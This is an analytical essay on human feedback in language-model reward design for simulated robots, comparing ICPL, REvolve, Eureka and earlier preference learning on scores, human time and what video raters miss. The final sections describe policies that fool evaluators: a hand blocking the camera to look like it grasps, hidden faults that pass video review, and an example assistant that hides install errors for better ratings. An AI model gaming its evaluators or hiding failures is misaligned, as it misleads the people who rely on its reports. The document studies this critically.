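| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

As before, each score is the best of five experiments, with the standard deviation in brackets. The Quadcopter is a drone that has to hover at a fixed point. Its score is its negative distance from that point, so 0 would be perfect.

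In Yu and colleagues' table, real raters score higher than no feedback on all five tasks. The paper counts only three of these as wins, which may be because the advantage on the Humanoid and AllegroHand is only about 1%. Yu and colleagues also describe the real raters' results as comparable to the simulated rater's or slightly lower, which is fair for most tasks, but on ShadowHand the real rater's score was 19% lower.

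The table scores policies by the task metric, and nobody asked viewers which policies they liked better. The simulated rater should score higher than real raters because it selects by that same metric. The results therefore show how closely people can match the metric's selections by watching videos. Real raters achieved about two thirds of the simulated rater's gain over no feedback on the Ant, a third on ShadowHand and less than a tenth on the Humanoid.

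The metric also helped determine the volunteers' scores. In each experiment, the volunteers picked the final video, and Yu and colleagues recorded the highest metric score from any checkpoint in that policy's training, although the video showed the policy at the end of training. They then reported the experiment with the highest score of the five. Somebody who uses ICPL because they have no metric can't choose the best experiment this way. In the one Humanoid volunteer session that the paper describes in full, the last chosen policy scored 6.98, well below the published 8.39.

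Reporting the best of five also flatters the most erratic method. If results follow a bell curve, the best of five lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the average on average. Subtracting that amount gives a rough idea of an ordinary run:

| Task | No feedback | Simulated rater | Real rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.6 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Humanoid | 6.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| ShadowHand | 6.6 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
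| AllegroHand | 14.7 | 20.7 | 16.6 |

These estimates come from five runs each and could be far from the true values. The Quadcopter is missing because its scores can't rise above 0 and clearly don't follow a bell curve. With a real rater, the Quadcopter's best run ended 0.018 from the target, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so the worst of the five runs was more than half a unit away.

By these estimates, real raters look considerably better than in the published table. On the Ant, their lead over no feedback grows from 1.8 points to about 4. Feedback may improve the best possible result only a little but prevent many bad ones, which probably matters most to someone who will run the search once.

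The volunteers' policies came out better even though the condition without feedback also had an advantage in choosing its winner. That condition used the metric to select the best of its 30 candidates without error, while the volunteers had to pick theirs from videos.

The volunteers also worked with a different language model, GPT-4o, while the simulated rater worked with an older version of GPT-4. The scores without feedback presumably come from the older model too, because they match those from the earlier experiments with the simulated rater to the last digit. GPT-4o may therefore account for some of the real raters' lead over no feedback, and for some of the difference between real and simulated raters, whichever scored higher. Repeating the condition without feedback on GPT-4o would show whether the model explains any of the lead over no feedback, and it would need no volunteers.

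### What the jumping humanoid was compared with

The strongest vote for human guidance was for ICPL's jumping humanoid, which won 17 of 20 votes. The jump it was compared with came from five separate searches without feedback, each with six batches of six candidates. A volunteer chose the best video from those searches, and the voters saw the two jumps in random order.

An 85% share would correspond to an Elo gap of about 300 points, far larger than any gap between the human and automatic versions in REvolve. With only 20 voters, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

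In this experiment, a person chose the final video for both the guided and the unguided search. The unguided jump was the best a volunteer could find among up to 180 candidates, so the guided search must have won because of something that happened before the final choice. That could be the volunteer's selections, the reward traces included with them in the prompt, or the chance to revise earlier code. As with Eureka's humanoid, the vote compared only one pair of policies. The paper refers to the guided search as one trial and doesn't give the total number of trials.

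The experiment also doesn't show that people beat a metric, because it included no search guided by a metric. Yu and colleagues argue that a height metric would have accepted the one-legged take-off, which they call the "leg-lift jump". That much is convincing, because raising the leg lifts the centre of mass before take-off and lowering it again prolongs the time in the air, so the movement that looks wrong would improve the score. They add that such candidates hardly improve in later rounds and don't develop into a human-like jump, but they report no search that selected by height.

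A designer who had seen the leg-lift jump could write a better metric. The simulator provides the contact force of each leg separately, so the metric could require both feet to push off together. Comparing human feedback with a search that used this metric would have been a harder test than comparing it with a search that had no feedback. The metric might still have missed other things that make a jump look human, and having people vote between its jumps and those from human feedback would have shown how much those things matter.

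### Who selects, what the model reads and who judges

A human-guided search can differ from an automatic one because people select the candidates, give the language model more text to work with, or pick or judge the final policy. Most of the comparisons change more than one of these at once.

| Comparison | Selection during the search | Text for the language model | Judge of the final policies |
|---|---|---|---|
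| Eureka, critique or metric | None, or by metric | Comments, or component traces and scores | 20 students |
| REvolve and its version of Eureka, raters or metric | By raters, or by metric | Traces with comments, or traces alone | Metric and fresh raters |
| ICPL, real or simulated rater | By a volunteer, or by metric | The same kind of text | Metric |
| ICPL, real rater or no feedback | By a volunteer, or none | Earlier code and traces, or nothing | Metric |
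| ICPL's jump, real rater or no feedback | By a volunteer, or none | Earlier code and traces, or nothing | 20 volunteers |

Only ICPL's comparison of real and simulated raters changes who selects the policies without changing the text, apart from the switch to GPT-4o. People had no overall advantage, but the policies were scored with the same metric that the simulated raters used to choose them. The Gran Turismo experiment kept the selection the same and changed only who wrote the comments, and a person's comments worked much better than a language model's.

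These results suggest that when a usable metric exists, people contribute more by describing what is wrong than by choosing the best candidate. Without one, a person has to choose, and the jumping humanoid experiment shows that a volunteer can do so from videos. But the results come from different tasks, language models and judges, so a direct test would be much more convincing.

Such a test needs four kinds of search, all with the same language model, number of candidates and training statistics in the prompt:

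- the metric selects and nobody comments;
- the metric selects and people comment on the winner;
- people select and don't comment;
- people select and comment.

Choosing the final policy requires no additional training. When a search ends, the researchers can pick two winners from the same pool of candidates, the one with the highest metric score and the one the raters prefer. New raters who don't know where the policies came from then compare the winners from all the searches, and the researchers also score those winners with the metric. Both evaluations are necessary because each search is likely to do best by the standard that guided it.

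In a fifth kind of search, the model would receive comments that people had written about a different candidate. If these mismatched comments helped as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from the longer prompt or the push to change the code rather than from what the raters observed.

The number of searches matters more than the number of votes. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the normal spread between searches, the experiment would need about eight searches of each of the four main kinds, or 32 in total. This is hardly practical at REvolve's scale, where a single driving search takes about 350 hours on 16 GPUs. An ICPL search on the Humanoid takes about 16 hours on one machine, so the training for all 32 would take about three weeks.

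In some searches the metric selects policies and people comment on them, while in others people do both. If the comments matter most, new raters should rate the policies from both kinds of search about equally. If selection matters more, they should rate the metric-selected policies lower, especially on tasks like the jump, where the obvious metric rewards the wrong movement.

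## How much human time does the loop take, and what does it save?

Judging one generation of REvolve's cars takes each rater roughly 12 to 23 minutes, and training the next takes about 50 hours. Most of the loops alternate minutes of watching with long waits, so counting judgements measures only part of the burden.

### Minutes of watching, days of waiting

REvolve uses 200 comparisons per generation, or 1,400 over seven generations. Hazra and colleagues don't report how long the judging took, but at 35 seconds a clip, watching them all would take about 14 hours if the two clips in each comparison play side by side and about 27 hours if they play one after the other. Ticking the feedback boxes takes extra time.

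An ICPL volunteer watches 30 videos over five rounds and then chooses among the five winners. Yu and colleagues don't give the length of the videos. If each runs for 30 seconds and the volunteer watches the winners again at the end, the search takes about 18 minutes of the volunteer's time. Written critiques probably take about as long. Eureka's rater wrote four comments, which would take 12 minutes if watching each video and commenting on it took three.

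Of these loops, only live correction has a measured time, a median of 56 seconds per chat turn. Liang and colleagues report that successful sessions averaged two to three turns and failed ones five to six.

| Loop | Judgements per search | Attention | Training before the next judgement | Machine time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, driving | 1,400 comparisons | 14 to 27 hours, shared among the raters | 50 hours | 5,600 GPU-hours |
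| REvolve, humanoid or robot hand | 1,400 comparisons | 14 to 27 hours, shared among the raters | 24 hours | about 2,700 GPU-hours |
| ICPL, humanoid | 11 answers, counted as 49 comparisons | about 18 minutes | about 3 hours | 16 hours on one A100 machine |
| Eureka with critiques, humanoid | 4 comments | about 12 minutes | under 5 hours | under a day on eight A100s |
| Live correction | 2 to 3 messages in a successful session, 5 to 6 in a failed one | 2 to 6 minutes | none | a 128-core machine during the chat |

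The Eureka row gives upper limits, taken from the much larger automatic search.

Waiting times in practice can be much longer than the training times in the table. ICPL's training on the Humanoid took 16.4 hours with a simulated rater, which answers at once. With volunteers, each experiment lasted two to three days. Training accounts for only a quarter to a third of that time, although Yu and colleagues attribute the duration to the training in every round. The rest was probably idle time, because when a round finishes at midnight, the next can't start until the volunteer wakes up. Each volunteer ran five experiments, which would take 10 to 15 days if run one after another. Yu and colleagues suggest training a single policy continuously while the reward changes, so that people wouldn't have to wait for a new policy each time.

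Liang and colleagues' 35 users, by contrast, completed about 350 sessions a day, or ten each. Many of those sessions failed, and the failed sessions took time too. With the original language model, users succeeded in 39.4% of sessions on unseen tasks. If failed sessions ran for five and a half turns, users spent about 10 minutes for every task they successfully taught. With LMPC-Rollouts, the fine-tuned model, the same calculation gives about four and a half minutes. Successful sessions became only slightly shorter, so most of the saving came from fewer failures.

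REvolve's computing costs far more than its human judging. Sixteen A100 GPUs running for 50 hours in each of seven generations add up to 5,600 GPU-hours. Even at an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost $5,600, while 27 hours of judging at the US minimum wage would cost less than $200. Hazra and colleagues observe that the scores level off by the fifth generation. Stopping there would have saved 400 comparisons and 1,600 GPU-hours on the driving task, but nobody running a new search knows in advance when the scores will level off.

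### A comparison can take four seconds or a minute

Before language models wrote reward code, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which of two video clips a person would prefer, and used its output as the reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). People compared 700 pairs of clips for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

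These numbers are larger than ICPL's 49, but the clips lasted only one or two seconds and people answered in three to five seconds. At that rate, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes. The experiments with hired raters needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

Each of REvolve's comparisons takes 35 to 70 seconds, versus about four seconds for Christiano and colleagues. REvolve also uses 1,400 comparisons, twice as many as they used for their robot tasks, so it takes well over ten times as much human time. Their driving task needed nearly as many comparisons as REvolve: they used about 1,300, or roughly an hour and a half of human time, to teach a car in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. This suggests that 1,400 comparisons isn't a small number by the standards of reward learning. But Enduro is much simpler than REvolve's simulated city, so we can't conclude that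 the older method would take less human time there.

Christiano and colleagues found that shorter clips weren't always better, because people needed a while just to understand what was going on in a very short one. The network learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked people about whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time.

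*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used clips of up to 200 time steps because clips of 50 proved too short for people to assess the behaviour. Participants spent about an hour on the study, including the instructions, and each person's ratings were enough to train a reward function.

Raters also avoid most of the waiting with the older method. Its network learns while the policy is still training, so a rater can answer hundreds of queries in one sitting as new clips arrive. In ICPL and REvolve, raters judge only finished policies, so they have to come back for every round.

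### ICPL's thirtyfold saving

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort in preference-based learning by a factor of at least 30. They compare it with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which train a reward network from preferences. Each of these methods received 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 answers from a simulated rater, while ICPL received 49. The factor of 30 is the ratio of 1,500 to 49, and using 15,000 instead would give a factor of about 300.

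The table shows the highest score that any of the three methods reached with 49 and with 15,000 comparisons. The last column shows the score when GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without any feedback. Each score is the best of five experiments.

| Task | Best reward network, 49 comparisons | Best reward network, 15,000 comparisons | ICPL, 49 comparisons | GPT-4 without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
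| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Anymal | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 12.04 | 9.35 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 9.23 | 8.31 |
| Cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 13.23 | 9.48 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 25.03 | 23.88 |

Anymal is a four-legged robot that has to follow commands for speed and direction. Every method reached the maximum on two easier tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball.

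ICPL clearly outperforms a reward network trained on 15,000 comparisons, but so does GPT-4 without feedback, on all seven tasks. Most of the advantage therefore comes from what the language model already knows and from the task description and simulator code in its prompt, none of which the reward network has.

The reward networks also seem to have had problems that more comparisons couldn't solve. PEBBLE scored 0.26 on ShadowHand with 49 comparisons, 0.27 with 150, and 0.25 with both 1,500 and 15,000. SURF scored 4.31 on the Humanoid with 150 comparisons and only 3.53 with 15,000. If 300 times as many comparisons make no difference, a ratio of comparison counts is a poor measure of efficiency. One possible cause is that these networks learned from whole trajectories instead of short segments, but Yu and colleagues say they also tried segments and those didn't work.

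The saving in time may also differ from the saving in comparisons. If a rater took four seconds to answer each of 1,500 queries about one- or two-second clips, the job would take 100 minutes, about six times the 18 minutes estimated for ICPL. Yu and colleagues ran the three other methods on whole trajectories, which would take longer to judge, so ICPL's advantage over them would be larger.

For somebody who already has a language model, the search without feedback is a more useful comparison. A person could let the model write 30 reward functions, train all the policies and pick the best video at the end, which takes 29 comparisons in one sitting. ICPL needs 49 comparisons and a visit after every round. With a simulated rater, its scores were up to 40% higher, though not on the easiest tasks. A person choosing the best of 30 by eye, without the task metric, would probably do somewhat worse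 than the last column suggests.

GPT-4's first batch already contained a working reward for balancing the pole and for balancing the ball. When that happens, people can stop after five comparisons, which are enough to find the best of six videos.

### REvolve and the 650,000 clips

Hazra and colleagues also say that REvolve needs far less data than training a reward network from human preferences, though they didn't train such a network. They reason that it would need a large model because it would take video as input. For comparison, they cite Kinetics, a dataset of 650,000 clips that researchers use to train a common video classifier, and a self-driving dataset of more than 1,000 hours that 20 cars recorded over four months.

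Neither dataset shows how many preferences a reward network would need for this car. Kinetics is used to train networks to distinguish many kinds of human activity, which is a much broader task. A reward network for the car also wouldn't need video, because it could use the same variables as REvolve's reward code, such as speed, steering and distance from the planned path. Christiano and colleagues' networks for simulated robots used this kind of data and needed 700 answers. Their Atari networks, which learned from images, needed only 5,500, although the results were less consistent.

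REvolve might still need fewer answers than a reward network on the same driving task. To find out, researchers would have to give both methods the same 1,400 comparisons and have new raters judge how the cars drive. Whatever the result, REvolve has the advantage of producing code that people can read.

### What would a fitness metric have cost?

A human-feedback loop replaces writing a fitness metric, so it saves the time that writing one would take. Nobody seems to have measured that time. Eureka's metrics came with the benchmarks, and so did those that ICPL's simulated rater used.

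Many of these metrics are very short. Anyone who knows the simulator could type the running humanoid's speed metric or the cabinet's success check in a minute, though choosing and testing the cabinet's threshold of 0.39 takes longer. REvolve's driving metric takes more work because somebody had to choose each of its ten constants, including a tolerance of 0.5 metres from the path and a cut-off at 4 metres.

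Researchers have studied how much time and effort it takes to write rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people tuned four reward weights for a robot arm and finished significantly faster when they tuned the weights for each environment separately than when they looked for one set that worked everywhere. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners spent about 90 minutes each in sessions where they chose between finished reward functions. The time it takes to write a task metric could be measured in the same way.

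The full loop is hard to time partly because each attempt needs a training run. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, say this is why most reward design tools, including those based on language models, don't suit interactive user studies. Their own study avoided training while people worked. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They tried to find weights that agreed with a domain expert's earlier comparisons of 148 pairs of clips. Six of them also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well each set of weights agreed with the expert.

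The practitioners without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time. Those with the score made 44 adjustments on average, and their policies landed on the pad 63% of the time. Even with all eight reward terms already written, people made dozens of adjustments and often ended up with a poor reward. By contrast, the metric that Muslimani and colleagues used to grade the results fits in one sentence: the lander succeeds if it touches down with at least one leg on the target pad. The study didn't time the writing of that metric, but it almost certainly took fewer than 50 attempts.

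Coding agents have further reduced the human time needed to build success checks. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents train real robots to do precise tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties. A person first supplies a few minutes of recordings of successes and failures. The agents then write a program that distinguishes them and refine it with human feedback. The check for pin insertion combines visual alignment, gripper height and estimates of force. The check for threading a zip tie uses two camera views to avoid false positives and takes less than 150 milliseconds.

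Xiao and colleagues say the human effort is needed only once, because every later experiment on every robot uses the same check. With eight robots working in parallel, the agents reached a near-perfect success rate on pin insertion in about 40 minutes. To replace the check, a person would have had to watch all eight robots at once. Besides making a few minutes of recordings, people also review the program and help set up safety limits and automatic resets. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many hours the review and setup took. The check's output is also limited to yes or no. People can easily record a few good and bad pin insertions, but they can't record a humanoid jumping well until one has learned to.

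### One search or many

People spend most of the time a metric requires before the first search, whereas raters have to judge every new search. If a metric takes W hours to write and check, and people spend h hours judging each search, the metric saves human time once the number of searches exceeds W/h.

A REvolve search takes 14 hours of judging, so even a metric that takes two full working days to write saves time by the second search. An ICPL search takes only 18 minutes of human time, so a metric that takes one working day to write saves time only after about 27 searches. The humanoid's one-line speed metric saves time in the first search. A metric would rarely be worth writing for a request such as "sit" to a robot dog, which takes a few minutes of live correction.

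These calculations favour raters when somebody needs a policy only once, but researchers usually repeat a search because training is noisy. Eureka's five runs per task produce up to 400 policies. If people had to choose the best policy in every round of 16 and then the best of the 25 round winners, they would make 399 comparisons per task. With clips as long as REvolve's, that would take 4 to 8 hours per task, or between 110 and 225 hours for all 29 Eureka tasks.

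Those hours would replace only part of what the metric does, because Eureka's reward reflection also includes fitness scores recorded during training. Judging ten snapshots taken during the training of each of 400 policies would mean watching 4,000 clips per task.

Reporting results also takes more human time without a metric. Xie and colleagues had no metric for their six locomotion tasks, so they watched 100 rollouts for each, 600 in all, and agreed on which ones had succeeded. They watched far fewer videos to improve the policies, and the feedback that went into the reward code in their experiments amounted to only 13 comments.

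When the task changes, old human judgements often become useless. If a car should now drive at 15 metres per second instead of 10, a programmer can change a few constants in the metric and rescore every old policy, but raters who preferred the slower car have to repeat their comparisons.

Some human judgements can be reused, though. REvolve's ratings carry over from one generation to the next. Muslimani and colleagues' expert compared 148 pairs of clips once, and those choices could then be used to check about 500 sets of weights without further judging. This works because the clips stay the same and only the reward changes, but the choices don't show how a newly trained policy behaves.

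Liang and colleagues reused 299 successful sessions for fine-tuning. Collecting that many successes would have taken users roughly 60 hours, including failed sessions, at the original model's success rate on the training tasks. The fine-tuned model saves five to six minutes on each new task that someone teaches, so it makes up those 60 hours after about 600 tasks. Teaching 600 tasks is a lot for a single laboratory but not for a company with thousands of robots.

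## What do people miss when they judge a policy from video?

A rater who compares videos of two humanoids can see how they run, but not how hard their motors work or what happens in unrecorded episodes. Raters misjudge policies for five main reasons. The video may not show the quantity that matters, the camera angle may be misleading, the failure may be too rare to appear in a few rollouts, the rater may put personal taste ahead of the task, or the answer form may have no place to record what the rater noticed.

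### Speed, force and commands

Yu and colleagues left one task, Anymal, out of ICPL's trials with volunteers. The robot's commands are random target velocities for moving forwards, moving sideways and turning, and people would have found it hard to tell from the video alone whether the robot followed its commands. A robot that walks steadily to the left looks equally competent whether it was told to go left or right.

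Policies for this task vary a lot in quality. When GPT-4 wrote rewards without feedback, the best of five searches scored −0.016, where 0 means perfect tracking. The standard deviation was 0.50, so at least one of the five must have scored about −0.9 or worse. A viewer might miss this difference, even though it is obvious from the scores.

In the other tasks, volunteers had to rely on indirect signs:

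| Task | What the metric measures | What volunteers looked for | Why that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Distance from a fixed point | Quick, efficient flight and a stable final position | A drone can hover steadily in the wrong place |
| Ant and Humanoid | Distance gained per time step | Time taken to cover the same distance, and posture | Robots run in different directions and with different gaits |
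| ShadowHand and AllegroHand | Number of target orientations reached in a row | How long the hand turns the object effectively, and how often the target changes | Nobody can measure the remaining angle by eye at every moment |

The Quadcopter entry is an inference, because the paper names no specific error for that task. Unlike with a running robot, viewers can count successes in the hand tasks, because the video shows the target orientation next to the hand and a new target appears as soon as the object reaches the old one.

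The volunteer who picked a humanoid policy that scored 4.52 over one that scored 5.94 had timed how long each robot took to leave the picture. If the scores reflect the speeds in the videos, the slower robot could have left first only if its direction made its path at least 24% shorter. But each score is the best from any point in training, while the video shows the policy at the end, so the volunteer may have picked the robot that was faster in the videos.

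The reward code from that session also contains a mistake that no viewer could have seen. The function that the volunteer chose in the first round has a "force penalty", which adds up the joint forces f and subtracts 0.01 × exp(−f) from the reward. Because exp(−f) shrinks as the force grows, the robot loses 0.01 for using no force and almost nothing for using a lot. The terms for unnatural poses and large joint commands have the same mistake. All three terms still had it in the fifth round, and by then GPT-4o had doubled their weights to 0.02.

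These terms are too small to have done much harm, but because of them, nothing in the reward discouraged violent movements. Selecting by speed wouldn't have removed the mistake either, because the fastest candidate in the fourth round, which the volunteer passed over, also contains it.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the penalties for large torques (the turning forces at the joints) from the standard rewards for their simulated robots. People can't see torques, so a reward that includes them represents human preferences poorly. Removing the penalties made the comparison between raters and the standard reward fairer, but torque still matters to anyone who wants to run a policy on a real robot.

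Exact thresholds are hard to see too. Hazra and colleagues' driving metric deducts points when the car is more than half a metre from its path or faster than 11.5 metres per second. A viewer would probably notice a car wandering across the road, but not one driving at 12.5 metres per second.

### A hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot policy that tricked its evaluators. The robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

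A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand some distance in front of an object can look as if it is touching it. When people preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, the reward network learned to give such positions a high reward, and training produced more of them. The policy didn't need to represent the camera for this to happen.

Reward code, by contrast, usually calculates the distance between hand and object from positions in the simulator, so blocking the camera's view earns the robot nothing during training. But a rater with a bad camera angle may still choose a policy that stops just in front of the object over one that grasps it, and the language model then revises the wrong code. The grasping case doesn't show how often this happens in reward evolution. The closest documented case in that setting is ICPL's humanoid, whose running direction made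 its speed hard to judge.

Programs that judge videos have the same difficulty. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a vision-language model that estimates whether a robot has succeeded. According to the paper, the model can't confirm success or failure when the video ends too soon or when the object or its target is out of view, which is common with wrist-mounted cameras.

Hazra and colleagues suggest studying how human feedback changes with the point of view, such as inside or outside the car. From the driver's seat, a rater would probably notice a late turn more easily than the car drifting towards a parked vehicle behind it.

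### A failure in one episode out of a hundred

If a policy fails in a share p of its episodes, the chance that a viewer sees no failure in n independent rollouts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy fails 1% of the time, a viewer who watches 3 rollouts has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. With 20 rollouts, the chance is still 82%.

| Share of episodes that fail | No failure in 1 rollout | In 3 rollouts | In 20 rollouts | In 100 rollouts |
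|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 1% | practically 0% |

A person would have to watch 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them. At 30 seconds each, that takes about two and a half hours for a single policy. ICPL's volunteers saw one video per candidate. Text2Reward's researchers watched 100 rollouts per task to grade their locomotion results, but they would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing such a failure.

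The formula assumes that the rollouts vary as much as the situations the robot will meet. If every video starts from the same position on the same floor, a hundred videos may show little more than one.

Raters also have trouble comparing policies from only a few videos. Suppose one policy fails 1% of the time and another fails 10%. A rater who sees one rollout of each will see two successes in 89% of cases and have to choose on some other basis. Luck can also make a bad policy look good. If six policies each succeed in only one episode out of five, there is a 74% chance that at least one of the six videos shows a success, and the rater will probably choose a policy that succeeded.

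These figures come from arithmetic, not observed failures, but policies from reward evolution do vary from episode to episode. Hazra and colleagues used REvolve's best driving reward to retrain a car in a new landscape with similar traffic. Each episode could last 1,500 steps, and the car lasted 1,146 on average, with a standard deviation of 297. A rater who watched only the beginning of an episode would often see good driving from a car that crashed later.

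Very short clips are also a problem because they lack context. Christiano and colleagues' system failed to learn to beat the first level of the Atari game Qbert from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on that project, describes an advantage of the method: a person has to review only about 0.1% of the agent's behaviour to spot and correct what they don't want. That is enough to correct a habit, which shows up in almost any clip. But if a failure happens once in a hundred episodes, most instances of it will be in the 99.9% that nobody reviews.

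### When the better-looking motion wins

When two policies both seem to succeed, people judge them by how they move. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at several laboratories compare policies on real robots and write down their reasons. In one session, both policies completed the task, but the evaluator preferred the one with "effective and rapid movements" because the other was sluggish. In another, both policies almost completed the task, and the evaluator chose the one that moved more decisively.

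One of ROSETTA's annotators, however, found a fast arm stressful to watch and asked for it to slow down. A search guided by that annotator's feedback would move away from the behaviour these evaluators liked.

People also sometimes put their own taste ahead of the task. Most of the students who judged Eureka's humanoids chose the slower one, although the task was to run as fast as possible. A ROSETTA annotator preferred a gentle push that never got the ball to its destination. Whether these choices count as errors depends on what the person giving the instruction wanted. The students chose wrongly if that person wanted a fast robot, but they corrected the instruction if "as fast as possible" was a careless way of asking for a good runner.

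A preference for confident movement is partly practical, because the way a policy moves gives a viewer some evidence about episodes they haven't seen. The evaluator who preferred the more decisive policy noted that the other had succeeded "by chance after multiple attempts". A policy that needs several lucky attempts will probably fail more often than one that goes straight to the object. But this evidence can mislead. A video of a humanoid running smoothly straight ahead would make it look reliable even if it falls whenever it has to turn.

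Many rating scales don't separate whether the robot succeeded from whether the rater liked how it moved. In the user study of *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), participants rate each policy video from 1 to 5 based on both whether the robot follows the instruction and how well it moves. This works for comparing methods overall, but a 3 would be ambiguous as feedback for a language model. It could mean that the robot succeeded clumsily or that it moved well but failed, and these call for opposite changes to the reward.

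### Five boxes to tick

In the paper's example, REvolve's raters tick boxes covering five aspects of driving: collision avoidance, lane keeping, consistent speed, handling of intersections and turns, and smooth steering.

The simulated streets contain parked cars, moving cars and moving animals. A rater may dislike how closely the car passes an animal, but the closest option on the feedback form is collision avoidance, and there was no collision. If the rater marks collision avoidance as a problem, GPT-4 may raise the collision penalty, which doesn't help when the car already avoids collisions. If the rater marks it as satisfactory, the feedback omits the complaint. The form also has no place to report that the car slows down for no reason at one particular corner.

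A positive tick can also be misleading. Raters mark collision avoidance as satisfactory when they see no collision in a short clip, so a car that crashes once every ten minutes would usually get the tick. The tick then encourages GPT-4 to leave the collision term unchanged.

ICPL's form is even narrower. Volunteers can mark only a best and a worst video, so they have to guess when they can't compare the videos. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that they couldn't compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data.

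### Mistakes that more raters cannot fix

Some errors are lapses of attention. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means they get even the clearest comparisons wrong 5% of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a system for comparing robot policies, first tests its raters on ten pairs of videos with known answers and accepts those who get at least eight right.

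A few extra raters can correct for one person's occasional mistakes. If three people are each wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if the video doesn't show a fault, all three will miss it.

In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), 17 people watched videos of conversations between people and robots and tried to tell from the users' faces and body language whether the robot had made a mistake. A majority misjudged more than half of the videos that contained a miscommunication. On average, 59% of the viewers correctly identified the videos without one. The viewers judged human reactions, not robot movements, so these rates don't carry over to rollouts. But the result shows that a majority can be wrong when a video gives too little evidence.

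Selecting policies from video favors faults that raters all miss. In a hypothetical batch of 16 humanoids, ten fall or spin, three run well, and three run equally well but use forces that would damage a real robot. The hidden fault affects 3 of the 16, or 19%. After the rater rules out the visible failures, 3 of the remaining 6 have it, so the winner has a 50% chance of being faulty. If the extra force also makes a robot run faster, the chance is higher. The winner's code then becomes the parent of the next batch.

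A larger batch is more likely to contain a policy that looks best because of a hidden fault. If 2% of candidates have a fault that makes them look better than every sound policy, at least one will appear in 11% of batches of six, in 28% of batches of 16, and almost certainly somewhere in a search of 400. Searches judged by people are small, which offers some protection. In the 2017 grasping system, by contrast, the policy trained directly on a prediction of what raters would like, which selects far more strongly for faults that raters miss than choosing among 30 candidates does.

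Some mistakes in evolved reward code survived because they didn't show. Examples include ICPL's reversed penalties, the wrong sign in the printed reward for REvolve's best car, and the gripper target that ROSETTA's code set too high. In all three cases, people approved a policy that had learned to move well enough anyway.

### When looking good and being good come apart

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this bias mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study programs that infer a reward from the choices of people who see only part of what happened.

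Let s be a complete rollout and G(s) its true value. The rater sees only O(s), such as a video from one camera. Several different rollouts could have produced that video, and B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability that the rater assigns to each possibility s′. The apparent value of the rollout is the average over these possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

If the apparent value is higher than the true value, the difference is the overestimation error E⁺. If it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error E⁻. Now average everything over the rollouts of a policy π, and write J for its true value and J_obs for its apparent value:

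J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

A policy can therefore look better because it is better, because raters overestimate it more, or because they underestimate it less. If the policy that looks best is not the best one, it has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best policy. By the equation, it must then have a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the policy wins by making raters overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Neither term implies that the policy intends anything.

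A robot hand can illustrate both, with invented numbers. Holding the object is worth 1 and not holding it is worth 0.

- The open policy works in full view of the camera and holds the object in 60% of rollouts. Its true value and its apparent value are both 0.6.
- The bluffing policy puts the hand in front of the object and never holds it. Its true value is 0.
- The hidden policy also blocks the view but holds the object in 90% of rollouts. Its true value is 0.9.

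When the hand blocks the view, a trusting rater might think there is an 80% chance that it is holding the object. The bluffing policy then has an apparent value of 0.8 and beats the open one. This error is called deceptive inflation. A sceptical rater might put the chance at 30%. The hidden policy then has an apparent value of 0.3 and, although it is much better, loses to the open policy, which is easier to check. This error is called overjustification. Making raters more suspicious therefore replaces the first error with the second.

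Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user may assume that the assistant skipped it, when the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If the user is trusting enough, hiding errors gets better ratings than showing them.

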